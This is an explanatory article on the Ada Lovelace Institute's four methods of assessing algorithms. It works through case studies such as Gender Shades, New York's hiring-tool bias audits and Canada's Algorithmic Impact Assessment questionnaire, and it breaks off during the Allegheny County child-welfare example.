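# "Examining the Black Box": the Ada Lovelace Institute's four methods of assessing algorithms

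## What did the 2020 report distinguish, and why?

An algorithm is a set of steps that a computer follows to turn inputs into an output, such as a score, a ranking or a yes-or-no answer. Governments and companies use algorithms to help decide who receives a benefit, which posts stay on a website and how courts sentence offenders. An algorithmic system includes the algorithm, its data, the organisation that runs it, and the people who use it or are affected by its results. Outsiders can seldom see how such a system works. At best they see its inputs and outputs, and engineers call a system like this a "black box".

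In April 2020 two British organisations, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the charity DataKind UK, published *Examining the Black Box*, a short guide to ways of checking algorithms. Its main argument is that people calling for such checks tended to use two terms, "algorithm audit" and "algorithmic impact assessment", for four different practices. The guide names these bias audit, regulatory inspection, algorithmic risk assessment and algorithmic impact evaluation.

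### Authors, readers and the confusion they saw

The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018 to work on data and AI in the public interest. DataKind UK helps charities use data, relying on volunteers who are mostly data scientists working in industry. The report has no named individual authors. The two organisations thank nine contributors and readers, including Reuben Binns, who had co-written an overview of an AI auditing framework. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, was drafting that framework at the time. Open Society Foundations supported the work.

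The authors wrote mainly for policymakers, but also for anyone who builds, buys or encounters an algorithmic system. They reviewed research and policy documents and talked to experts from several disciplines. They do not say how many experts they consulted or how they searched the literature, so readers cannot retrace how the authors arrived at the four categories and have to judge the categories by their usefulness.

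There was a lot of confusion about methods for assessing algorithms. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil had called for algorithm audits in a 2016 book, while the ICO used "auditing" to mean a broad check on compliance with data protection law. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, had proposed algorithmic impact assessments for public agencies, and the Canadian government turned the idea into an online questionnaire. Germany's Data Ethics Commission recommended risk assessments in 2019. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought policymakers were enthusiastic about these methods but vague about the details, partly because the terms were ambiguous and partly because some methods were much more developed than others.

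### Two meanings of "audit"

Social scientists use "audit study" for a kind of field experiment. The Institute cites a test of American employers as an example. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented CVs. They usually sent each employer four CVs, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, they randomly gave one CV a name that Americans associate with Black people and the other a name that Americans associate with white people. "White" applicants needed about 10 CVs to get one callback, and "Black" applicants about 15. Because the researchers had assigned the names at random, they could attribute the gap to the names.

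Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, trace the audit method to economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, who used it in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, trace it further back, to civic groups that worked with researchers on race relations in the 1940s and 1950s. Sandvig and colleagues proposed using the method on internet platforms, and the Institute drew on their paper for its account of how to do so.

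Policymakers and computer scientists understood "audit" differently. Policymakers, like most people, thought of accountants. A financial auditor tries to check all of an organisation's accounts against a set of rules, with the organisation's knowledge and with access to its books. Computer scientists had borrowed the word from experimenters, whose audit studies test a single suspicion and, as Sandvig and colleagues point out, work only if the subjects don't know about the test. To separate the two meanings, "Examining the Black Box" called the experimenter's version a bias audit and the accountant's version a regulatory inspection.

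### Two meanings of "impact assessment"

The term "impact assessment" can refer to a study done before or after a plan takes effect. A developer may have to study the likely environmental effects of a dam or a road before building it, and an organisation may have to do the same for privacy before using personal data in a risky way. These are forecasts, made while the plans can still change. Governments also use the term for a study of what a policy did to the economy or the population after it took effect.

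In discussions of algorithms, "impact assessment" had come to mean both forecasting effects and studying results. Canada's questionnaire is a forecast, while a study of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, compared outcomes before and after the tool was introduced. The Ada Lovelace Institute called the first kind an algorithmic risk assessment and the second an algorithmic impact evaluation. "Examining the Black Box" concedes in an endnote that even the umbrella term "algorithmic impact assessment" is odd, because an environmental impact assessment concerns effects *on* the environment, but an algorithmic one concerns the effects *of* algorithms.

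### The four methods

In a bias audit, the auditor tests a specific hypothesis about unequal treatment, usually by race, sex, age or a similar trait. The auditor compares the system's inputs with its outputs and does not normally read the code. The Institute's case study is *Gender Shades*, a test of commercial face-analysis software.

A regulatory inspection checks a whole system against law or norms. Inspectors may look at code, data and documents, but "Examining the Black Box" stresses that they should also look at the organisation's procedures and how staff behave around the system. They therefore need either the operator's cooperation or legal powers.

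In an algorithmic risk assessment, before a system goes live, the people creating or buying it work out how it could affect its users and wider society, and how to reduce any harm. Since they do this internally, they can examine details that the public never sees. An algorithmic impact evaluation is a study of how the system affected a population once it was running. Independent researchers can carry it out, though they may need data about the people the system has processed.

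The Institute set the four side by side, and the table below condenses its comparison.

| | Bias audit | Regulatory inspection | Algorithmic risk assessment | Algorithmic impact evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What is under assessment** | Bias in a system's results | A system's compliance with regulation or norms | Possible effects on society | Effects on users or on the population concerned |
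| **When** | After deployment | After deployment, potentially ongoing | Before deployment, potentially ongoing | After deployment |
| **By whom** | Researchers, investigative journalists, data scientists | Regulators, auditing and compliance professionals | Those who create or commission the system | Researchers, policymakers |
| **Origin** | Social science audit studies | Regulatory auditing in other fields, such as finance | Environmental and data protection impact assessments | Policy impact assessments |
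| **Maturity in 2020** | More established for algorithms, but limited in scope | Emerging among regulators, who need skills and capacity; more established in tech firms' compliance teams | Some established methods in other fields; new to algorithms and short of evidence | Established method elsewhere; new to algorithms and short of evidence |

### One benefits model, four assessments

Suppose a council buys a model that scores every housing benefit claim from 0 to 100 for the risk of fraud or error. Officers hold back payment on any claim above 70 until they have checked it. This example is invented, but the campaign group Big Brother Watch claimed that real councils had secretly used algorithms to give fraud risk scores to 540,000 benefits applicants, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Campaign group calls for public register of algorithms used by councils*. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests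 AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions was testing a model to pick out claims for Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit, for staff to review.

A bias auditor might suspect that the model gives higher scores to claimants born abroad. To test this, the auditor would make up pairs of claims that differ only in country of birth, run them through the model and compare the scores. That takes only black-box access, meaning the ability to put claims in and read scores out. Such access is easy to get for a public website but not for a council's benefits model, because claimants may never see their scores and an outsider who filed invented claims would be lying to a public body. Vecchione and colleagues describe another approach, in which claimants use their data protection rights to obtain their own records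 and pass them to researchers. The researchers would then have real cases but no control over what went into the model.

An inspector would check whether the council's whole arrangement complies with data protection and equality law. To do so, the inspector would examine the scores, read the supplier's contract, find out what the council tells claimants, and ask officers how often they overrule the model. The inspector can do this only if the council and the supplier cooperate or the law compels them to.

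The ICO has held an inquiry somewhat like the inspection the Institute had in mind. Bonner (2023), then a deputy commissioner there, wrote that it covered 11 local authorities, a range of suppliers and the Department for Work and Pensions. The ICO found no evidence that algorithms in the welfare system had harmed claimants, and understood that officials were meaningfully involved before any final decision. But Bonner describes consultation and mentions no test of the models themselves, so the inquiry is weaker evidence than a full inspection would be.

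The risk assessment comes earlier, before the council signs the contract. Staff would ask who could lose out and how badly. For example, the model might flag a claimant with irregular earnings as suspicious, and the claimant might miss a month's rent. Staff could then limit how long officers may hold a payment, or decide not to buy the system. They need the project's plans and the supplier's technical details, which the council is well placed to demand as a customer. There are no results to examine yet, so the assessment depends on how well staff imagine what could go wrong.

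A year after launch, evaluators could find out what had actually happened, including whether officers had caught more overpayments and whether honest claimants had waited longer or given up. They would compare claims from before and after the model was introduced, or compare the council with similar ones that had no model. They would need case records but not the model's code. They would also have to separate the model's effects from those of anything else that changed that year. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that in public services it was getting harder to tell the effect of a policy from the effect of the algorithm that implements it.

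A model that does well in one assessment can still do badly in another. The model might treat foreign-born and British-born claimants alike, but its use might be unlawful because the council never told anyone about it. Lawful use of the model could still push families into arrears.

### Where the categories overlap

The four methods in the table can overlap, because the authors split the two umbrella terms on different principles. They divided audits by scope and standard (testing one hypothesis about bias, or checking a whole system against the rules) and impact assessments by timing. For example, they mention a company that runs a bias audit on the hiring system it is building, although their table places bias audits after deployment. Such a test could also be a sensible part of a risk assessment.

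*Examining the Black Box* states that one of its categories, inspection, may include another, the bias audit. DataKind UK's *Understanding the impact of algorithms* likewise describes the bias audit as one inspection tool among many. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute listed three techniques for bias audits: collecting a website's output automatically ("scraping"), using fake accounts ("sock puppets") and recruiting real users. All three reappear among the six tools for inspectors in its *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021).

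Timing doesn't cleanly separate risk assessments from evaluations either. The report advises continuing a risk assessment after launch, when staff are observing real effects, much as an evaluator would. It also describes human rights impact assessments first as a precursor to risk assessments and, a few pages later, as something people typically do after the fact. The two kinds of assessment also differ in who can produce them. The people who want to launch a system usually write the risk assessment, whereas an evaluation can come from outsiders with data, so a reader has reason to trust the two differently. Gupta (2021) therefore understates the distinction in *Examining the Black Box*, a summary of the report for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, by concluding that time is the only difference between them.

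The term "bias audit" also covers different kinds of measurement, with different weaknesses. Vecchione and colleagues note that an audit study in social science is by definition an experiment, while many so-called algorithm audits are not. Many high-stakes algorithms never receive a person's race or sex as an input. If the council's model doesn't use country of birth, the auditor's matched claims will get identical scores, and the auditor won't learn whether the model flags foreign-born people more often because of, say, their short address histories. So auditors commonly compare how real groups fare, or how often the system is wrong about each group.

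As a result, nobody can use the scheme to sort assessments into the four categories without extra rules. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) has such a rule in its scheme for coding recommendations about AI testing. When an item could count as either "evaluation" or "audit", the coder should normally choose "evaluation". "Examining the Black Box" has no rule for ambiguous cases, and it also uses its own terms inconsistently. Its chapter on risk assessment at one point defines "algorithmic impact assessments" as studies that begin before deployment, which leaves out half of what the report had put under that term.

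For someone drafting a law, though, knowing what to ask for matters more than whether the categories are mutually exclusive. According to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, legal texts that mention an "audit" may mean an organisation's assessment of itself or a rigorous review by independent outsiders with access to the data. Each of the Institute's terms indicates who usually does the assessment, when they usually do it and what access they need. A legislator who wants inspections has to give a regulator powers, and one who wants impact evaluations has to get researchers money and records. Being specific also guards against what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls the "expectations gap", the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what auditors have a mandate to check.

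Readers cannot assume that other papers use the Institute's vocabulary. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), "audit" covers only examinations of the technology, while "assurance" also covers examinations of the process around it. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) uses "evaluation" for structured procedures that produce evidence about a system's properties, whether or not the system has been used on the public.

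### How ready the methods were

"Examining the Black Box" told policymakers that many of the methods it named were not "ready to roll out". Bias audits had been used on algorithms the longest, but their scope was narrow. Technology companies had some practice in internal compliance checks, while regulators had no developed method for inspecting an algorithm and few examples to learn from. The Ada Lovelace Institute doubted that a standard method was possible, because algorithms are used in fields as different as social media moderation and high-frequency trading.

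The gap between enthusiasm and evidence was widest for risk assessments. Policymakers were excited about them, but "Examining the Black Box" said there were no known published case studies of either the Canadian questionnaire or the AI Now process in use. Impact evaluation had well-tested methods from social science, but it lacked both published studies of algorithms and organisations willing to give independent researchers access.

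"Examining the Black Box" therefore called for research on whether the methods work, as well as how to carry them out. It asked whether companies fix their systems after a bias audit, and whether risk assessments change how systems are designed. It also asked auditors and regulators to share their failures along with their successes. It raised further questions about regulators' legal powers and skills, which the Institute took up itself. SCL's *Ada Lovelace Institute report* (2020), a notice for technology lawyers, mentions plans for workshops on inspection in digital media platforms, pricing and competition, and equalities.

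## What can a bias audit or a regulatory inspection show?

A bias auditor starts with a testable hypothesis, for example that a program that labels photographs as male or female makes more mistakes with dark-skinned faces. The auditor then has to decide which groups to compare, how to tell who belongs to each, which inputs to use and what to measure, such as the error rate, before running the inputs through the system and comparing the outputs.

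A bias audit's result holds only for the groups, inputs and measure that the auditor chose. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that racial and gender categories differ between societies and that few standard benchmarks for bias exist. A system that treats men and women alike may still discriminate in a way nobody thought to test.

### Three ways to get the data

In a scraping audit, the auditor writes a program that sends many requests to a website or to its application programming interface (API), which lets one program query another. This is cheap and yields a lot of data, but it mostly captures what any visitor could see. Scraping may also breach the site's terms of service. American researchers feared prosecution for this under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. By 2020, however, a district court had ruled that breaching a site's terms to test for discrimination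 did not violate the act.

A sock-puppet audit is closer to the experiments with invented CVs. The auditor creates fake accounts that differ in one trait and watches how the system treats each. That gives the auditor control, but fake users may not behave like real ones, and a platform that spots the accounts can delete them.

In a crowdsourced audit, the auditor recruits real users. Volunteers for the British project Who Targets Me, for instance, install a browser extension that records the political advertisements they see. This shows the auditor what real users experience, but the volunteers chose to take part and differ from one another in many ways. If older volunteers see different advertisements, the cause may be their age, their location or what they read.

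### *Gender Shades* and the re-test

The Institute's example of a bias audit is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which used APIs to test commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The programs came from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, which is owned by the Chinese company Megvii. The researchers assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and labelled each by sex and by skin type, using a scale developed by dermatologists. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, notes that the disparities were larger when the researchers considered sex and skin type together than when they considered either alone.

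Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. All three original targets had released new versions within seven months of the first audit.

| Error rate for darker-skinned women | First test | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
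| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

The Ada Lovelace Institute reported the improvement as a "17.7–30.4% reduction in error rate", but those figures are percentage points. In relative terms, IBM's error rate roughly halved and that of Face++ fell by almost nine-tenths, so a reader who takes the figures as relative changes will greatly underestimate the improvement.

Raji and Buolamwini thought it mattered that the first audit named the companies and tested several competitors at once. The figures fit that explanation but don't prove it. The first audit didn't test Amazon or Kairos, so they may have been improving too, from a worse start. The second audit also used the same photographs as the first, so it didn't show how well the new versions did on other faces. *Saving Face* (2020) tested Microsoft, Amazon and the company Clarifai in October 2019 on several tasks, including guessing age and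 detecting smiles. Darker-skinned women were still most often the group with the least accurate results.

These results are for products from the late 2010s, so a buyer can't use them to judge the face-analysis software on sale now. Researchers have since examined newer systems with the same concern in mind. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) measures gender and skin tone in pictures from two image generators, one from Google and one from OpenAI. Image generators are harder to audit than face classifiers. A classifier is right or wrong about each photograph, but there is no correct answer to what "a person" should look like, so the auditor has to choose and defend a benchmark.

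### New York's compulsory bias audit

In 2021, the New York City Council passed Local Law 144, which bars employers from using an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit results and notify candidates. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page.

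In these audits, unlike in *Gender Shades*, the employer hires the auditor. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Working it out* calls this a "second party" arrangement, as opposed to an investigation by independent researchers or journalists. The auditor usually works from records of real applicants rather than sending test cases through the tool.

The main number in such an audit is the impact ratio. The auditor works out the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool passes 30% of women and 40% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group scoring above the median for the whole sample. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, so the tool in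 the example would fall short. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 has met its duty under that law and can keep using the tool.

A ratio of 0.75 doesn't explain why women got through at a lower rate. The tool might mark applicants down for career breaks, or the men who applied might have had more relevant experience. Nor does a ratio of 1 prove that the tool works well, since choosing applicants at random would give a similar result. The law also covers only sex and race or ethnicity, so an audit can be complete without any figures on age or disability.

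A further problem with auditing scoring tools is that comparing groups at the median ignores the rest of the distribution, as Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Local Law 144* before enforcement began. They work at Holistic AI, which went on to carry out many of the audits. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the top 20 scores all belong to men and the employer interviews the 20 top scorers, no woman gets an interview.

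For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is not strong evidence of discrimination on its own, because an audit contains many ratios and some describe very small groups. It does show that auditors were publishing unflattering results.

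Missing data was a bigger obstacle. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and auditors leave such people out of the ratios. At the selection rates above, a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, for a ratio of 0.75. If another 50 applicants did not state their sex, and all were women the tool rejected, it selected 30 of 150 women, or 20%, and the ratio falls to 0.5. If it selected all 50, the ratio rises to 1.33. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They call the assumption behind that figure unlikely, and when they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, it was 28%.

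Some of the audits had little to do with actual hiring. The city's rules allow "test data" when an employer has too few records, and 16% of the reports used it. In some of these, the auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. The rules also let employers pool their records, so a company can post an audit that includes little or no data on its own applicants. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, attribute part of the problem to the decisions the rules leave to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. The rules also don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

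### Who complied?

In early 2024, few employers had published audit reports or notices to candidates. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), an Ada Lovelace Institute study based on interviews with auditors and other experts, counted about 20 published audits in a city with some 200,000 employers.

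Neither count gives a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many employers use a tool that the law covers. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool "substantially assists" their decisions. An employer that says a human always makes the final choice can conclude that it doesn't need an audit, and an outsider can't easily prove otherwise. The absence of a report may therefore mean either that the employer broke the law or that the law did not apply, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

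The enforcing agency was poorly placed to find out. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the City Council that the department she led was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources when the law passed, and had received few complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, offered another explanation for the shortage of complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The staff also rechecked 32 companies whose published audits the department had reviewed, and found at least 17 potential problems where the department had found one.

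The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and enforcement may now be changing. *Don't Try This in New York City*, a November 2026 alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has a new commissioner, more staff and money, and a research and analytics division. The firm tells companies to list their automated hiring tools. The alert is a lawyers' forecast and doesn't show that more employers have complied.

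Groves also recorded some benefits of the law. It gave auditors a standard test, and some auditors told her that it had led companies to adopt wider responsible AI practices. But she concluded that the law had failed to curb unfair hiring.

### What can an inspector ask for?

A regulator with the right powers can examine more than a table of ratios. To inspect a hiring tool, it could read contracts and question staff, as with the council's benefits model. It could also demand the records of rejected applicants and require the company to run the tool on test cases while inspectors watch. New York's department has moved a little in this direction by agreeing to use interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate.

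The list also includes code, but reading it alone reveals little. In a system that learns from data, programmers write the instructions for learning, and the system's behaviour then depends on a large set of numbers it derives from past examples. An inspector could read every line of a CV-screening program, find no mention of sex, and still not know that the trained model marks down graduates of women's colleges. Code is more useful for narrower questions, such as which facts about an applicant go into the model and what its makers trained it to predict. The Ada Lovelace Institute called code review a slow and controversial way to understand a large system.

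The Institute later held workshops and published research on the practicalities of regulatory inspection, collected on its *Regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* project page. The Institute's 2021 report on technical methods for inspecting social media platforms covered code review, user surveys and API access, as well as the three bias-audit techniques. Regulators can combine these methods. For example, they might learn of a type of harm from a user survey, then test for it with fake accounts.

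The Institute's 2020 case study of inspection was the ICO's draft guidance, which covered governance, fairness and transparency, data minimisation and security, and people's rights over their data. The Institute had no finished inspection to describe, and the draft was only a plan for inspections, so it gave no evidence of what inspectors would find.

The ICO later carried out audits of this kind on companies that supplied AI tools for finding, screening and selecting job applicants, and published the results in November 2024. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and some inferred people's gender and ethnicity from their names. Some suppliers collected more personal data than they needed and kept it indefinitely. The ICO made nearly 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them, in full or in part.

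Comparing selection rates could not have revealed how long a supplier keeps data. The finding about names is also relevant to New York, where some auditors told Groves they had guessed applicants' ethnicity and gender from their names to fill gaps in the records, although the city's rules forbid it. Companies took part in the ICO's audits voluntarily, so a supplier with something to hide could have declined, and the results may not be typical of the market.

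Groves says other public bodies have used such powers sparingly, and names the Netherlands Court of Audit as one that has them. In 2022 the court examined nine algorithms used by the Dutch government, looking at governance, privacy and security as well as data and models. Six failed to meet its basic requirements.

### How much access does an auditor need?

With black-box access, an auditor can show that a system treats two groups differently on the cases tested. *Gender Shades* used only this kind of access, and the companies could hardly dispute its results, because anyone with the photographs could reproduce them. But the auditor can't rule out failures on untested cases, and can seldom say what causes a disparity. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors should also have access to a model's internal workings, documentation and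 training data. Examining the internal workings lets them search for failures more efficiently.

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should get at least black-box access, because it works for many kinds of system, suits standard tests, and exposes fewer trade secrets and less personal data than opening up the model. They also treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor states in advance what result would count against the system. On this view, a regulator should grant further access when the question requires it.

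The two positions are closer than the titles suggest, since Cen and Alur set a minimum and allow for more. Much of the remaining difference depends on the claim being assessed. Black-box access may be enough to prove that a tool disadvantages women, because a single well-designed test can show it. A company that wants to claim its tool is fair needs far more evidence, and a regulator deciding whether the company obtained its data lawfully has to look at records that querying the model won't reveal.

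Auditors often lack basic demographic data. Several told Groves that employers did not hold information on applicants' sex or ethnicity, or that the tool's supplier was reluctant to share it. One described a client that assumed a 50/50 split between men and women. Some companies argued that they could not be biased because they did not collect such data.

### When does an audit give false reassurance?

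Critics use the term "audit-washing" for presenting a weak audit as proof that a system is safe or fair. Gerchick and colleagues found likely examples in New York. One audit relied entirely on test data, and its accompanying dashboard showed every result in green. A supplier wrote that its audit had ensured "any biases" did not influence its screening features, but the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. Another auditor passed tools even when demographic data was missing for most applicants, and the researchers found no published case of it failing one.

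An auditor who depends on the client for future work has a reason to avoid reporting bad news. Local Law 144 bars auditors from having a financial stake in the product or the employer, but the employer still picks and pays them, and some auditing firms also sell advice on fixing problems. Groves recommends an oversight body and a public register of certified auditors, as in financial auditing. However, an independent auditor without the company's cooperation may get less data.

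Readers also need to know what the auditor examined. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find the date of a tool's first use, which the law requires, in 86% of the audits, and they couldn't find the type of job in 62%. They want employers to file each audit with the regulator in a standard format, include the tool's version number, and keep old audits online. Some auditors already go beyond the legal minimum. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes an audit for the New York law that also covers the company's governance and its assessment of risks. This makes the audit more like an inspection and gives readers some idea of whether anyone at the company is responsible for acting on a bad ratio.

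Even after an independent, well-documented audit, a biased tool can stay in use, because Local Law 144 doesn't require an employer to fix or withdraw a tool, whatever the audit finds. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, so some employers may think it safer to publish nothing and risk fines of $500 to $1,500 a day. Applicants can ask for another selection process, but Groves found that they may struggle to understand the statistics and may worry that opting out will count against them. Those who believe a tool has wronged them have to sue themselves.

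## What can a risk assessment or an impact evaluation show?

An employer in New York can publish a bias audit with poor results and carry on as before. Canada's federal government has tried to tie assessment to action through its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. Federal officials must assess an automated system before they launch it, and the result determines what else they have to do. The directive came into force in April 2020, the same month that the Ada Lovelace Institute published "Examining the Black Box".

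### How Canada's questionnaire works

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets administrative rules for federal departments, maintains the questionnaire and calls it an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. According to the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page of May 2026, the current version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, or what the department has done to manage the risk, and each answer carries points. A risk question might be about how long a decision's effects last, and a mitigation question might be about whether the system keeps an audit trail.

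The department divides its risk points by the maximum, 169, and the percentage determines the level. Up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), up to 50% is Level II (moderate), up to 75% is Level III (high) and anything above that is Level IV (very high). A department that earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points, which are awarded for good safeguards, deducts 15% from its risk score.

Suppose a Canadian department wants a fraud-scoring model like the British council's. The scores below are invented, but the maximums are real.

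| Area | Score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 12 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 5 | 8 |
| Impact | 28 | 52 |
| Data | 27 | 55 |
| **Risk total** | **90** | **169** |
| Consultations | 7 | 10 |
| Other mitigation measures | 55 | 67 |
| **Mitigation total** | **62** | **77** |

The risk score is 90 ÷ 169, or 53%, which is Level III. The mitigation score is 62 ÷ 77, or 80.5%, so the department gets the discount. This reduces the risk score to 90 × 0.85 = 76.5, or 45% of the maximum, which moves the model to Level II. With one fewer mitigation point, the mitigation score would have been 79.2%, the department would not have received the discount, and the model would have stayed at Level III.

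The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to consult their lawyers, test the system, monitor its results and give people a way to challenge decisions for systems at every level. Departments must also publish the assessment and keep it up to date. Systems at Level II and above need a peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, and the rules on the type of review and on human involvement get stricter as the level rises.

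A system with a low score gets much less outside scrutiny. One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, based on an older version of the questionnaire, covers a machine-learning system for managing Employment Insurance work. Officials gave the system 30 risk points, which made it Level I, so they did not have to arrange a peer review, notify clients or analyse how the system might affect men, women and other groups differently.

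### What the score means

A score of 53% reflects how the system's owners judged their own project, using questions and weights that the Treasury Board Secretariat chose. It doesn't mean that 53% of claimants will come to harm, or that the chance of harm is 53%. The weights are also debatable. For example, questions about data carry slightly more points than questions about the impact on people's rights, health and income.

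The instructions also tell officials who don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But on a risk question, officials who don't know whether their model works equally well for disabled clients may get a lower risk score than officials who have checked and found a problem.

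The questionnaire is still useful because it makes a team write down why it wants to automate a decision, whom it has consulted and how a client can appeal, while the plan is easy to change. Officials complete it at the start of the design phase and again before launch to check that their answers match the system they built.

### Has the questionnaire changed any systems?

In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute found no published case study of the questionnaire in use. Its report described in detail a different risk assessment, for RAMSES, a European project to build software for tracing financial cybercrime. Trilateral Research, one of the project's eleven partners, assessed the software's effects on privacy and ethics. The Institute recorded the assessment's aims, but not whether it led to changes in the software.

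Canadian departments have since published completed questionnaires. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* has one from 2021 on software that recognised travellers' proof of vaccination, and one from August 2025 on facial recognition for passports. In November 2025 the immigration department released an assessment of a model that helps decide whether foreign students can extend their study permits. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, interviewed a Canadian immigration lawyer who uses these documents to understand the systems that affect clients' cases.

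The portal doesn't show what share of the required assessments departments completed, because it lists only the ones they published. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat acknowledged other weaknesses in a consultation document, *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, including in peer review, periodic review and the timing of publication. Officials proposed requiring departments to publish each assessment before the system went live, along with a summary of the peer review. The directive now requires departments to publish the assessment before launch.

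There is good evidence that experience has changed the questionnaire and the rules around it, but much less that the questionnaire has changed a system. This is partly because a department has to publish only its final assessment. An outsider would also need the first assessment to see whether the process led officials to drop a risky feature. Many records on the portal have a later "modified" date, but a department may have corrected the wording without changing the system.

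### Who judges, and who has to act?

The Ada Lovelace Institute later designed its own risk assessment for the National Medical Imaging Platform, a planned NHS collection of scans that companies and researchers could use to develop AI. *Algorithmic impact assessment: a case study in healthcare* (2022) describes the process. Applicants for the data would first write down the harms their project might cause, then discuss the project with patients and members of the public at a workshop and revise what they had written. A committee would consider the result when deciding whether to grant access, and the assessment would be published.

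This design deals with two weaknesses of the Canadian questionnaire. The project's owners aren't the only people judging it, and an applicant who ignores an obvious harm may not get the data. The NHS in England announced that it would pilot the process, but the announcement doesn't show that any applicant completed it or changed a product as a result.

An assessor who has no power over a system's owner can only make recommendations. Facebook commissioned a human rights impact assessment of its systems in Myanmar and then, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, acted against its recommendations. An algorithmic impact evaluation has the same weakness, because a researcher who finds harm usually has no power to stop it.

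There are three common replies to this objection. Publication lets lawyers, journalists and campaigners use the findings, as the Canadian immigration lawyer does. Outside review makes it harder for an owner to overlook a problem. The law can also require some actions, as Canada's directive does. However, the Canadian requirements depend on the system's impact level and mostly concern procedure. A department with a Level IV system has to take more precautions, but a high score alone doesn't oblige it to abandon the system.

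### What would have happened anyway?

An impact evaluator can study real results, but has to compare them with what would have happened over the same period without the system, which researchers call the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so the evaluator has to estimate it, and a different estimate can reverse the conclusion.

The Institute's example of an impact evaluation was the Allegheny County study. The county, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child mistreatment. State law requires it to investigate allegations of abuse, but staff can decide whether to investigate less urgent reports, such as those about neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. These less urgent reports made up 79% of the total in 2017.

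In August 2016 the county gave its hotline staff the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool uses public records on a family, including past contact with child welfare, courts and jail, to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. The highest scores lead to an investigation by default, though hotline staff can overrule this. The investigators who visit the family never see the score.

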